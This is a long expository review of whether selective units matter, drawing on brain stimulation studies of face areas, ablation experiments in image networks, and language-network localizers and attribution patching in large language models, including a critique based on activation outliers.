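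All five patients with electrodes on the right said faces changed. One, whose case was first published in 2012, said the examiner's face had "metamorphosed" and the nose had become saggy. In the original tests, he noticed only small changes in a television and a balloon, which he could not describe fully. Another said it was almost as if the examiner were a cat. None of the patients with electrodes on the left reported changes in faces. Four saw sparkles, coloured balls or moving lights, and the fifth noticed nothing. Yet the researchers had found almost as many face-selective sites on the left (12) as on the right (13), and some on the left were strongly selective.

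In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing in the human temporal cortex*, Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues (2020) found a similar mismatch between sites' selectivity for faces and the effect of stimulating them in a new group of patients. Stimulation distorted how patients saw faces at 6 of 24 face-selective sites (25%) and 3 of 28 other sites (11%). With so few sites, this difference could easily be due to chance. The 3 other sites where stimulation caused distortions were next to face-selective sites, and the current had probably spread to those.

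Location was a better guide than selectivity to whether stimulating a site had an effect. All nine effective sites were among the 31 in the posterior part of the fusiform gyrus, and none of the 21 sites further forward was effective. The side of the brain may also explain some failures, because three of the eight patients had electrodes only on the left. The ineffective sites could still contribute to something the patients were not asked about, such as remembering who a person is. Schrouff and colleagues describe the patients' reports as anecdotal because time and equipment at the bedside did not allow a controlled experiment, although they did include sham trials without current.

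Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017), in *Facephenes and rainbows*, stimulated face-selective sites in another patient's FFA while the patient looked at various objects. The patient saw an illusory face on top of whatever object was in view. Stimulating sites that preferred colour produced illusory rainbows. In both cases, the object itself looked unchanged.

Discover's *Facephenes* asks why the patient from 2012 saw distorted faces but no illusory ones. A case reported by Schrouff and colleagues suggests that the two effects are closely related. Stimulating a single site distorted the faces their patient was looking at, including his own in a mirror, and made him perceive a face when his eyes were closed. A patient's reports may therefore depend partly on what is in view during stimulation.

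Schalk and colleagues conclude that some regions of cortex are engaged exclusively in one mental process, even if their activity also carries information about other things. The illusory faces are good evidence that activity at these sites can produce the experience of a face, but weaker evidence that the sites contribute nothing to seeing other objects, because the current added activity rather than simply removing the normal response. A patient who says that an object looks unchanged might also miss a small impairment. Afraz and colleagues could detect a loss of two points because their monkeys typically completed about 1,600 trials in a session.

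The two groups disagree about whether silencing face-selective sites should impair the recognition of other objects. Schalk and colleagues' conclusion implies that it should not, whereas Afraz and colleagues expect some impairment. Silencing the sites while monkeys distinguish between objects would test both predictions.

### Ablating one unit at a time

In image networks, early ablation studies raised doubts about whether selective units matter. *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, from DeepMind, compared units' selectivity with their importance in three networks: a small one trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In the two convolutional networks, a unit was a whole feature map. The researchers set each unit to zero in turn, measured how much the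 network's error on test images increased, and compared that increase with the unit's normalised difference index.

Selective units were no more important than the rest. The correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, and the ImageNet network showed no advantage for selective units either. Depth probably explains part of the negative correlation. Units in early layers were less selective, and ablating them did more damage, so pooling the layers would make selective units look unimportant. When the researchers analysed each layer separately, they found no relationship in later layers, and the negative correlation came mostly from the early ones.

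The study also found that networks which had memorised random labels broke down faster under ablation than networks which had learned real patterns. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, those that did best on new images tended to withstand ablation best. This suggests that a network that generalises well depends little on any one unit, selective or not. The study's selectivity index is a weak point, however, because Gale and colleagues later found units that scored very high but were poor detectors of their preferred class.

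Zhou and colleagues replied in 2018 that overall accuracy can hide damage to individual classes. According to the summary in *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), ablating a class-selective unit reduced accuracy for particular classes, but gains in other classes often offset the loss.

A large drop in accuracy for one class is easy to miss in a network's overall accuracy. Suppose a network recognises 1,000 equally common classes, and an ablation cuts accuracy for one of them from 80% to 30%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. If 50 other classes each improve by one percentage point, overall accuracy does not change.

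Zhou and colleagues' result therefore does not contradict the first study, which measured total error. But it undercuts the conclusion that selective units are unimportant, since a unit can matter a great deal to one class and very little to total error. Selectivity was still an unreliable guide to a unit's function, because the class whose accuracy fell was not always the one the unit responded to most strongly.

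Redundancy is another problem. If ten units carry the same information, ablating any one of them may do no harm, so testing them one at a time would suggest that none matters. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues, who found the same weak link between selectivity and importance when they removed single units. When they removed more and more units together, however, the results suggested that selectivity was beneficial.

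### Training a network to be less selective

Ablation can show only how a network copes without units that were present throughout its training. It cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by changing what the network was trained to minimise:

loss = classification error − α × S

Here S is the average selectivity index of the network's units, and α sets how much selectivity counts, with negative values penalising it and positive values rewarding it.

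A ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57% without the selectivity penalty. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. With α at −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy returned to about its original level. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy further. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 changed accuracy by only 2%.

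Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest value of α that Leavitt and Morcos tried. At α = 5, the ResNet-18's accuracy had dropped to about 25%.

The penalty could make individual units less selective without making the network less selective, if each preference became spread over several units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty increased, so the selectivity had not simply moved from single units to combinations of units. In the last two convolutional layers, though, the maximum hardly changed. A classifier has to separate its classes by the final layer, so the layers just before it may have few other ways to represent them.

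The experiment shows that networks can classify images well when their individual units are much less selective than usual. The penalised networks had learned to work differently, though, so an ordinary network may still use its selective units. Leavitt and Morcos point out that they tested only image classifiers. Their index measures a unit's preference for a single training class, which may behave differently from a preference for a broad category such as faces.

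### Removing whole groups of selective units

Prince and colleagues used a localizer to identify face, body, scene and word units in every layer of a self-supervised AlexNet, the same network whose selective units they also compared with brain responses. They then set all the units of one kind to zero in the network's seven ReLU layers, without retraining it, and measured the damage to each class separately. Ablating all the units for a broad category together reduces the problem of redundancy.

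The network had learned without labels, so it could not name what was in a picture. Prince and colleagues first had to add a readout, a layer of weights that converts the activity of the last ReLU layer into a score for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They trained only these weights, w, to minimise

classification error + λ Σ |w|

The second term penalises every weight and pushes most of them towards zero, so each class depends on only a few units. About 85% of the weights ended up close to zero, compared with 5% without the penalty, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Before any ablation, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 61.5% of images.

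ImageNet has no class called "face", so Prince and colleagues looked for the ten classes that each ablation damaged most. They chose the classes using half of the test images and measured the damage on the other half. Ablating the face units lowered accuracy on their ten classes by 53.2 percentage points, while ablating the scene units raised accuracy on those same classes by 2.4 points. The other kinds of unit showed a similar pattern.

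Many of the classes that the network recognized less well after face units were ablated were dog breeds, but others were objects that often appear with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Ablating scene units impaired recognition of some places and large objects, and ablating body units impaired recognition of animals and clothing. Ablating word units affected recognition of padlocks and wallets, but also of insects. Prince and colleagues suggest that the effect on insects may reflect how little writing ImageNet contains.

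These separate deficits did not depend on the sparse readout, since the results held with an ordinary readout that could draw freely on every unit. Sparsity alone might have produced them, because a class that depends on a few units will suffer badly if those units are removed.

Dog breeds were probably not affected only because they are hard to tell apart, though that might make them the first classes affected by almost any damage. The scene ablation left the ten worst-hit classes unharmed, and ablating equal numbers of random units produced no meaningful variation in damage from class to class. Across all 1,000 classes, the damage from one kind of ablation was a poor predictor of the damage from another, with a correlation that averaged 0.02 and was −0.21 for faces and scenes.

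Prince and colleagues also found that ablating a group of units reduced accuracy more for classes that strongly activated the group, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activation and change in accuracy. They take this as evidence that a unit's activation indicates its importance. But some of the correlation follows from the method. Setting a unit to zero changes it a lot for pictures that activate it strongly and not at all for pictures that leave it at zero. The random groups had correlations near zero, but this may be because their average activation varied less between classes. Replacing each unit's activation with its average would be a better test.

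These findings are compatible with those from single units because the studies tested different things. Prince and colleagues removed many similar units at once and recorded the damage to each class, focusing on broad categories, whereas the DeepMind study removed one feature map at a time and measured total error. Prince and colleagues also examined what one particular network was using, whereas Leavitt and Morcos asked what a network could learn to do without. The researchers disagree about interpretation. The DeepMind team and Leavitt and Morcos treat selectivity as a poor guide to function, while Prince and colleagues treat strong activation as a fairly good one.

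The damage was also far larger than in the monkeys, but this does not mean that networks rely more on their face units than brains do on face cells. The 53-point loss was measured on the ten worst-hit classes after all the face units in seven layers had been removed. Afraz and colleagues suppressed only about a third of the evoked spikes, for a fifth of a second, in a millimetre of cortex in one hemisphere.

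Networks trained only on objects can recognise dogs and seat belts but are poor at telling people apart. In 2022, Dobs and colleagues trained one network both to identify faces and to classify objects, then looked for the filters that mattered most for each task. Removing those for faces impaired face identification more than object classification, and removing those for objects did the reverse.

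This is a double dissociation, and it arose in a network with no part designed for faces. But Dobs and colleagues chose the filters by how much harm removing them caused, not by what they responded to. A filter can be essential for telling faces apart without responding more to faces than to chairs, and a localizer would miss such a filter.

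## Language-selective units and the brain's language network

A vision network that has lost its face units can still classify many other pictures. Selective damage is harder to demonstrate in a language model, because the model receives every task as text. People can do a sum or sort objects without using words, and neuroscientists used this to argue that the brain has a separate language network. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for a counterpart in language models, using the same localizer that neuroscientists use to find the network in the brain.

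### How neuroscientists established the network

The localizer uses ordinary sentences, such as "Nobody could have predicted the earthquake in this part of the country". According to *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, participants see one word or non-word at a time, for 450 milliseconds each, and press a button when a picture of a finger appears after the string.

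The areas that prefer sentences vary slightly in location between people, so researchers locate them separately in each brain. *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* describes the usual rule, which keeps the 10% of voxels with the strongest preference inside each of five broad anatomical areas. Like a "top 1%" rule in a network, this rule always selects something, so researchers need other evidence to show that the selected voxels form a real system.

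*The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* compared six versions of the task and found that they identified highly consistent regions within each person. *The cerebellum specializes for language* notes that the contrast works for listening as well as reading, and in many languages. The contrast also activates some areas outside the classic network, including matching areas in the right hemisphere and parts of the cerebellum.

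*Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* provides a different kind of support. It grouped brain areas by whether their activity rose and fell together, without using sentences to define the networks. The same people then did the reading task, and only one of the resulting networks consistently responded more to sentences than to non-words.

The brain's language network responds weakly to many other mental tasks. In *The language network is not engaged in object categorization*, the average response to sorting objects was 0.42 on the study's scale, barely above zero and no different from the response to non-words. The response to sentences was about 1.5 higher. Arithmetic also produces little activity there, and reading computer code relies mainly on other areas that serve many kinds of demanding tasks.

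Brain scans cannot show whether people need the network for language, or whether they can reason without it, so researchers study aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. In 2000, Varley and Siegal described a patient who had lost the use of grammar but could still reason about causes and other people's beliefs. In 2005, Varley and colleagues reported that people with a similar loss could still calculate. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) concludes from both the scans and the patients that the brain's language mechanisms do not support non-linguistic thought.

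*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* cites objections to this account. Murphy and Woolnough argued in 2024 that the research relies too heavily on fMRI selectivity, and Forkel and Hagoort questioned the attempt to separate the form of language from its use.

### The same localizer in language models

AlKhamissi and colleagues studied 18 models in all, ten in each experiment. The ten in the language experiments ranged in size from GPT-2 Large to Llama-2-13B, which has 13 billion parameters.

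The researchers took the 240 sentences and 240 non-word strings from the human localizer and cut each to at most 12 tokens to equalise their length. They had to do this because a model's tokenizer keeps most common words whole but breaks non-words into pieces, so twelve non-words make a much longer input than twelve words. A model therefore received most of each sentence but only the first few non-words of each string, and the last token it received from a string will often have been a fragment. People in the scanner see whole non-words, so some of the units found in models may prefer complete words rather than sentences.

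The researchers recorded the last token's activations at the output of every transformer layer, so their units are coordinates of the residual stream. For each unit, they calculated Welch's t for the difference in activation size between sentences and non-words. They called the 1% of units with the highest t-values the model's "language network". This was 368 units in Gemma-2B and 2,048 in Llama-2-13B.

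The same coordinate counts as a new unit after each layer, even though each layer only adds to its existing value. In a 32-layer model, one coordinate with a steady preference for sentences could therefore appear on the list up to 32 times. Setting it to zero after layer 20 erases everything the first 20 layers have written to it, which is much more than the contribution of a single MLP neuron.

### What ablating the units did

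The researchers set the selected units to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing an equal number of units drawn at random from the rest of the model, repeating the random draw three times. Intact models completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". With its top 1% of language units zeroed, Mistral-7B continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With a random 1% zeroed, it still gave the usual ending.

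Three sets of tests measured the damage. SyntaxGym and BLiMP mainly test grammar. Each BLiMP item pairs an acceptable sentence with an unacceptable one, and the model passes if it gives the acceptable one a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. GLUE covers broader understanding, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. Averaging the published scores over the ten models gives these percentages:

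| Units set to zero | SyntaxGym | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 82.7 | 56.5 |
| Top 0.125% language units | 62.8 | 71.7 | 48.5 |
| Random 0.125% | 80.4 | 82.5 | 56.2 |
| Top 1% language units | 34.4 | 58.7 | 41.3 |
| Random 1% | 78.0 | 80.8 | 54.0 |

With 1% of units ablated, the two Gemma models and Llama-2-13B scored between 49% and 52% on BLiMP, which is about chance level (50%). The effect of the smaller ablation varied widely between models. Removing only 46 units cut Gemma-2B's SyntaxGym score from 80% to 38%, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored as well as before with 163 units removed.

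AlKhamissi told EPFL, the Swiss university where the study's lead author works, that "probably less than 100 neurons or so", about 1% of units, seemed extremely relevant to language. In the published tables, though, 1% is always at least 368 units. The smaller number fits Gemma-2B, but not every model.

Within GLUE, ablation reduced accuracy much more on tests of grammatical acceptability and sentiment than on two tests of inference. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the inference tests may depend on other units. Alternatively, the models may have had little accuracy to lose on those tests, since the average GLUE score was only 56.5% before any ablation.

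### Sentences, word lists, jabberwocky and non-words

A drop in performance does not show that the units respond as the brain's language network does. To compare the responses, AlKhamissi and colleagues used four kinds of string from earlier brain studies, which separate word meaning from sentence structure:

| Condition | Real words | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | yes | yes |
| Scrambled word lists | yes | no |
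| Jabberwocky | no | yes |
| Scrambled non-words | no | no |

Jabberwocky keeps grammatical words and endings but replaces the content words with invented ones, as in "after the bonter melivered the perlen". In people, the language network responds most to sentences, less to word lists and jabberwocky, and least to non-words. *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* describes this pattern as sensitivity to both word meaning and how words combine.

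Averaged over the ten models, the language units followed a similar order, while random units did not. The localizer had chosen the units for preferring sentences to non-words, so even with new stimuli, sentences were almost certain to rank highest and non-words lowest. The intermediate responses to word lists and jabberwocky are more informative. A unit that merely responded less to fragments of non-words would respond equally to sentences and word lists, and equally to jabberwocky and non-words. The intermediate responses suggest that the units' selectivity reflects more than a preference for whole words.

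The units also responded less to arithmetic, C++ code and random characters than to sentences. Code and arithmetic are common in the training data of many of these models, so it is harder to explain the units as responding to any familiar kind of text. However, the comparison covers only a handful of averages. In vision, the agreement between face units and the FFA looked much better over averaged conditions than over individual photographs, and the same could be true for language.

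### Predicting brain activity

AlKhamissi and colleagues made a finer comparison by testing whether the units can predict how the brain's response differs from one sentence to another. They fitted encoding models with a penalty on large weights and tested them on held-out sentences. One dataset came from 15 people who read short passages on 24 topics. The other came from five people who read 1,000 unrelated six-word sentences, with the responses averaged into a single number for each sentence.

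The researchers varied the share of units that the encoding model could use, and compared language units with random ones. A permutation test, which shuffles the labels "language" and "random" 10,000 times, gave these p-values for the difference:

| Share of units used | Single sentences | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03125% | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 0.0625% | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| 0.125% | below 0.001 | 0.138 |
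| 0.25% | 0.013 | 0.548 |
| 0.5% | 0.169 | 0.195 |
| 1% | 0.458 | 0.084 |

Language units predicted brain activity better than random units only when the sets were small. The advantage was significant up to 0.0625% of a model's units for the passages (23 to 128 units, depending on the model) and up to 0.25% for the single sentences (92 to 512 units). With larger sets, random units did about as well.

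The likely reason is redundancy, as it was when encoding models predicted the FFA almost as well without a network's face units. A large random selection of units contains enough of the relevant information, but a small one has to be well chosen. The language units are therefore a richer sample of that information than random units, but other units in the model also contain it.

Predicting brain responses well also doesn't show what the model and the brain have in common. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* attributes most of the similarity between models and the language network to the meanings of words, but the ablations in models had their largest effects on tests of grammar. The same units might predict brain responses because they reflect what a sentence is about, and affect performance on grammar tests for some other reason.

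### The outlier objection

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle accept that zeroing the selected units harms the models but dispute that this harm reveals a language network. Activations are seldom zero in normal operation, so setting them to zero can push the model into a state that training didn't prepare it for. Performance might then collapse regardless of what the units represent.

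The problem is worst for outliers, units whose activations can be 20 times as large as those of others in the same layer. Just storing their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a method based on differences in activation will tend to pick outliers because of their large activations, and that AlKhamissi and colleagues may have found and destroyed such units.

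This argument needs a correction about selection. Large activations alone will not get a unit selected, because a t-value does not depend on the scale of the unit's activations. Suppose one unit averages 20 for sentences and 19 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 2, and another averages 1 and 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both have a d-prime of 0.5 and, with 240 stimuli of each kind, a t-value of about 5.5, so the localizer ranks them equally.

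But selecting units by t-value doesn't exclude outliers either. Setting the large coordinate to zero removes 20 from the residual stream, of which only about 1 distinguishes sentences from non-words. If even a few outliers have a small, reliable preference for sentences, they will be selected, and zeroing them could cause most of the damage. AlKhamissi and colleagues report which layers the selected units are in but not how large their activations are, so we can't tell from the published results whether this happened.

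Research on outliers gives some reason to take the possibility seriously. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that extremely large activations tend to occupy the same few coordinates and to appear at the first token of a text. The localizer measures the last token, so it could select one of these coordinates for its ordinary behaviour there. Ablating that coordinate at every token would then also remove its extreme value at the first.

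Researchers have trained models with much smaller outliers and little or no loss in language performance, so a model does not need such large values to process text. But a model that developed them during training may still depend on them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* tested small models, with up to 290 million parameters, whose design gave them another channel for producing their answers. The same pattern of outliers reappeared in that channel, which suggests that the outliers have a function but does not show what it is. If that function is general, removing the outliers would harm language along with everything else.

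Hanna and colleagues also criticize Zhang and colleagues for removing a "core linguistic region" from a model without checking that the harm was limited to language. AlKhamissi and colleagues leave the same gap, because their tests, SyntaxGym, BLiMP and GLUE, all consist of language tasks. They acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot understand its input and so fails any task given in words. None of these experiments produced a counterpart to the patients who lost grammar but could still calculate.

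### Why random units are a weak control

Random units would reveal the outlier problem only if the random sets contained outliers, and most would not. Suppose that two coordinates are outliers throughout a 32-layer model with 4,096 coordinates. That makes 64 outlier units out of 131,072. The chance that a random selection misses all of them is approximately

- for 1% of units: 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53
- for 0.125% of units: 0.99875⁶⁴ ≈ 0.92

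A random set of the smaller size would almost always look harmless, even if any outlier in it would have been disastrous.

Equal numbers of units also do not mean equal disturbance. Zeroing a set of coordinates in one layer moves the residual stream by a distance of

√(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

where the a's are the activations removed. Zeroing one coordinate with an activation of 20 moves the stream as far as zeroing 400 coordinates with an activation of 1. A transformer also rescales the stream before each block reads it, usually by dividing by its overall size. Removing a very large value therefore makes all the remaining values larger after the rescaling, including those that have nothing to do with the ablated unit.

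In Gemma-2B, one of the randomly chosen sets of units seems to have included a few critical units by chance. The model's SyntaxGym score was still 79.5% after a random 0.5% of units were ablated, but it averaged 65.9% across three random sets of 1%. If two of those three sets left the score at 79.5%, the third must have cut it to about 39%, almost exactly the score after ablation of the model's top 0.125% of language units. The published average does not show whether the scores were divided this way.

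A better control would use units that have no preference for sentences but come from the same layers as the language units and include the same number of distinct coordinates. Their activations should also match in typical size and variability at both the first and last tokens. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social &amp; Mathematical Tasks* adds the least active units as a second comparison, but these are even less useful against this objection because removing them disturbs the model least.

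If a model has too few outliers to form a matched set, the experimenter could drop the outliers from the language set and repeat the ablation. If the large deficit remained, outliers would not explain it. Setting each ablated unit to its average activation instead of zero would also help.

The remaining requirement is a task that does not involve language. Hanna and colleagues used two such tasks for another purpose: completing bare sums such as "25 + 3 =" and repeating the last of four random tokens. Either could be used here if the intact model does it well. If the localizer has found a language network, a model without those units should fail BLiMP but still add and repeat. If the units are outliers with a general function, removing them should impair all three abilities.

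### Replies to the objection

In the published version of their study, AlKhamissi and colleagues still set the selected units to zero and compare them with random units, and they do not respond to the criticism on their project page. The closest thing to a reply is a study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who used the same kind of localizer to compare grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Greta Tuckute worked on both studies.

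Their strongest evidence comes from selecting units with random labels. If units ranked highest simply because they were outliers, the same units should rank highest even with random labels, but the selections from two halves of the data hardly overlapped. This fits the fact that a t-value does not depend on the scale of a unit's activations. The test leaves open whether some outliers respond reliably more to one condition. Sentences also differ from non-words in many more ways than two versions of a sentence differ from each other, which gives outliers more ways to respond differently.

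The evidence about ablation is less reassuring. Localized units did more harm than random ones whether Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced activations with zero or with an average, but the difference was much smaller with an average:

| Ablation | Loss from localized units | Loss from random units |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, 0.5% of units | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| Zero, 1% of units | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| Zero, 5% of units | 15.17 | 12.72 |
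| Average, 1% of units | 7.88 | 5.82 |

For 1% of units, using an average instead of zero reduced the difference in accuracy loss from 5.9 percentage points to 2.1.

Even setting units to an average value was not a clean test of the outlier explanation. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe the average as taken over all units in all layers. If it was a single value, an outlier unit set to it would still have been far outside its usual range. In five of the seven models the average was almost zero, so this ablation was nearly the same as setting units to zero, and the effects of the two ablations on the different grammatical phenomena correlated at 0.988 or more.

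Outliers would also produce the jump in damage from removing random units, from 1.68 points at 1% to 12.72 at 5%. In the example with 64 outliers, a random 5% of units would include at least one outlier about 96% of the time. But damage could also build up simply because more units are removed, so the jump alone does not establish that outliers are responsible.

In a later study, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing the selective harm that was missing. They replaced the activations of MLP neurons with their values from another input. Doing this to the language neurons reduced accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks of other kinds. They chose these neurons by attribution rather than with the sentence localizer, so the result supports a separation between language and other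 abilities but does not show that the localizer finds it.

Hanna and colleagues also point out that ablation can identify units that are necessary to a model but cannot show that those units are sufficient. The word "network" suggests a set of units that work together to process language. Areas of the brain's language network at least show coordinated activity even when people are not reading sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not test whether their units interact more with one another than with the rest of the model.

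### Linking groups of units to brain networks

Another approach skips the localizer and looks for groups of units whose activity follows that of whole brain networks. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this with BERT and three generations of Meta's Llama models in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*. Their brain data came from 59 people who listened to the same spoken story in a scanner. They treated each output value of the feed-forward blocks as a unit, which gave 9,216 units in BERT and 131,072 in each Llama model.

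The researchers fed the story's transcript to each model and matched the units' activity to the timing of the brain scans. They then summarised all the units with 64 time courses by minimising

‖X − DA‖ + λ Σ|A|

Here X holds the activity of every unit over time, D holds the 64 time courses, and A holds the weights that reconstruct each unit's activity from those time courses. The penalty λ keeps most weights at or near zero. Each unit was assigned to the group whose time course had the largest weight for it.

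Next, Sun and colleagues used the same 64 time courses to predict the activity of every voxel. The weights for each time course form a map of the brain, which the researchers compared with 17 previously identified networks. For one time course in Llama 3, the map showed higher activity in the language network and in two networks that help direct attention, and lower activity in part of the visual cortex.

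Sun and colleagues conclude that groups of units mirror the brain's functional organisation, and that this organisation becomes more compact in more advanced models. Most maps, however, involved several brain networks, so the groups do not correspond one to one with networks. The 64 time courses accounted for only about half of the variation in the Llama units. One comparison supporting the claim about more advanced models used three time courses from Llama 3 and four to six from each of the others. Sun and colleagues list the fixed number of time courses and the use of a single story among the study's limits.

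A more general difficulty is that the story drives activity in both the model and the listener. For example, long, complicated sentences might raise the activity of a group of units that tracks sentence length, and also make listeners concentrate harder, which raises activity in an attention network. The two time courses would correlate well even though the units do nothing that resembles attention. Sun and colleagues compared only trained models, so they could not tell how much of the match came from the story itself. They also did not ablate any units, so they could not tell whether the models used the groups at all.

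Language models can also match brain data from outside the language network. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) measures how much an area prefers sentences separately from how consistently it represents a concept in different formats, and connects language models with areas that represent concepts consistently. A model may predict an area's responses because both reflect what a sentence is about, even if the area also responds to a picture of the same thing.

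Combining ablation with brain prediction gives stronger evidence, though the results still need careful interpretation. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) took six models and removed from each a core of parameters shared across English, French and Chinese. The models then predicted brain activity less well, mainly in the frontal and temporal language areas. But the same lesion disrupted the models' language processing in general, and prediction can fall furthest in the areas where it was best before the lesion. A loss concentrated in language areas could therefore come from broad damage to the model rather than from the removal of a part that corresponds to those areas.

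## Whether language and different kinds of reasoning use separate neurons

Brain scans suggest that people use different brain areas for language and for different kinds of reasoning. Thinking about what someone else believes or wants engages the theory of mind network, which includes the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. Arithmetic, logic and computer code engage the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond more strongly as a task gets harder. A third network responds when people reason about physical objects.

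Two studies looked for similar divisions in language models, with conflicting results. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa and colleagues found no units whose removal specifically harmed social or mathematical reasoning. Han and colleagues found largely separate neurons for language and for three kinds of reasoning.

### Localizers for social and mathematical reasoning

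Jamaa and colleagues studied 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images, with the method that AlKhamissi and colleagues had used for language. The models had 3 billion to 90 billion parameters.

The social localizer came from brain research. It compares ten stories about a false belief, such as one where someone doesn't know an object has moved, with ten stories about an outdated photograph. Both kinds of story involve something that no longer matches the world, but only the first requires the reader to think about a mind. The mathematical localizer compares 100 sums using numbers from 100 to 200 with 100 sums using numbers from 1 to 20.

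The researchers averaged each residual-stream coordinate over all tokens, ranked the coordinates by t-value and set the top 1% to zero. For comparison, they zeroed the bottom 1% and 15 random selections of 1%. They then gave the models three sets of false-belief questions and three sets of mathematics questions.

Ablating the top units did not reduce accuracy significantly more than ablating the controls. On MATH, a set of 4,914 written questions, ablating the bottom units reduced accuracy more than ablating either the top or the random ones. On all three false-belief tests, ablating the units from the mathematical localizer reduced accuracy more than ablating those from the social localizer.

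The result for the bottom units makes more sense given how they were chosen. Jamaa and colleagues call them the least active units, but selected them for having the lowest t-values, which can be strongly negative. A unit with a t-value of −20 responds reliably more to easy sums than to hard ones, so it may well matter for mathematics. Units with t-values near zero would have been a better control. The mathematical localizer could also miss important units, because a unit that responds equally to every sum ends up in the middle of the ranking.

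It is harder to explain why disabling the mathematical units lowered performance on social tests more than disabling the social units did. The researchers did not match the two sets for activation size, so disabling a few mathematical units with unusually large activations could have impaired the model generally. If that was not the cause, the result suggests that at least one localizer failed to identify the units it was designed to find.

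### Ranking neurons by their effect on the answer

Han and colleagues ranked MLP neurons by attribution, an estimate of how much each one affects the model's answer. Their method, attribution patching, starts with two inputs that differ slightly but require different answers (a minimal pair). For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is".

An experimenter could run the model on the first phrase, replace one neuron's activation with its value from the second, and measure how much the model's preference for "are" falls. This exact test is called activation patching. In a model with 2.5 million MLP neurons, it would take 2.5 million runs for each pair. Attribution patching instead estimates every neuron's effect at once:

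attribution = (z − z′) × g

Here z and z′ are the neuron's activations for "keys" and "key", and g is the gradient, which measures how quickly the preference for "are" grows as the activation rises.

If a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and its gradient is 0.2, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. Another neuron has activations of 9 and 1 but a gradient of zero. A localizer that compared plural with singular phrases might rank this neuron first, but attribution patching gives it a score of zero because it does not affect the verb. A neuron with the same activation for both phrases also scores zero, even if the model could not answer without it. The method therefore finds neurons that affect which of the two answers the model gives, but misses others that the model needs.

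The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line as the activation changes. If δ = z′ − z, the actual change in preference is

g·δ + ½h·δ² + smaller terms

where h describes how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, with its sign reversed so that a loss counts as positive. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way later parts of the network respond, so a neuron's own properties give little warning of it.

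These errors can be large. In one test of connections between model components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relationship between estimated and exact effects (R² of 0.27), and the estimates were about double the exact effects. In a GPT-2 test described in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), just four components produced 80% of the error. *AtP* (2024) shows that the method can also miss important components, especially in attention blocks.

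Han and colleagues checked their selections by changing the neurons' activations. This guards against wrongly included neurons, since changing them would have little effect. It cannot reveal neurons that the estimate missed, and if two kinds of reasoning share some of those neurons, those kinds of reasoning will look more separate than they are.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

The study used 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. Each task consisted of minimal pairs. In one social task, Ali has just won or lost a competition, and the model must infer how Ali feels. In one physical task, someone drops a rubber duck or an iron chain into water, and the model must predict whether it floats.

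Han and colleagues tested six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, using only pairs for which the model answered both versions correctly. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest scores, which came to 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons selected for both by the number selected for at least one.

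Overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. This means that two tasks shared roughly 23% of their neurons if they came from the same domain and 6% if they did not, so even similar tasks had mostly different neurons. Random selections of this size would overlap by about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains shared far more neurons than expected by chance.

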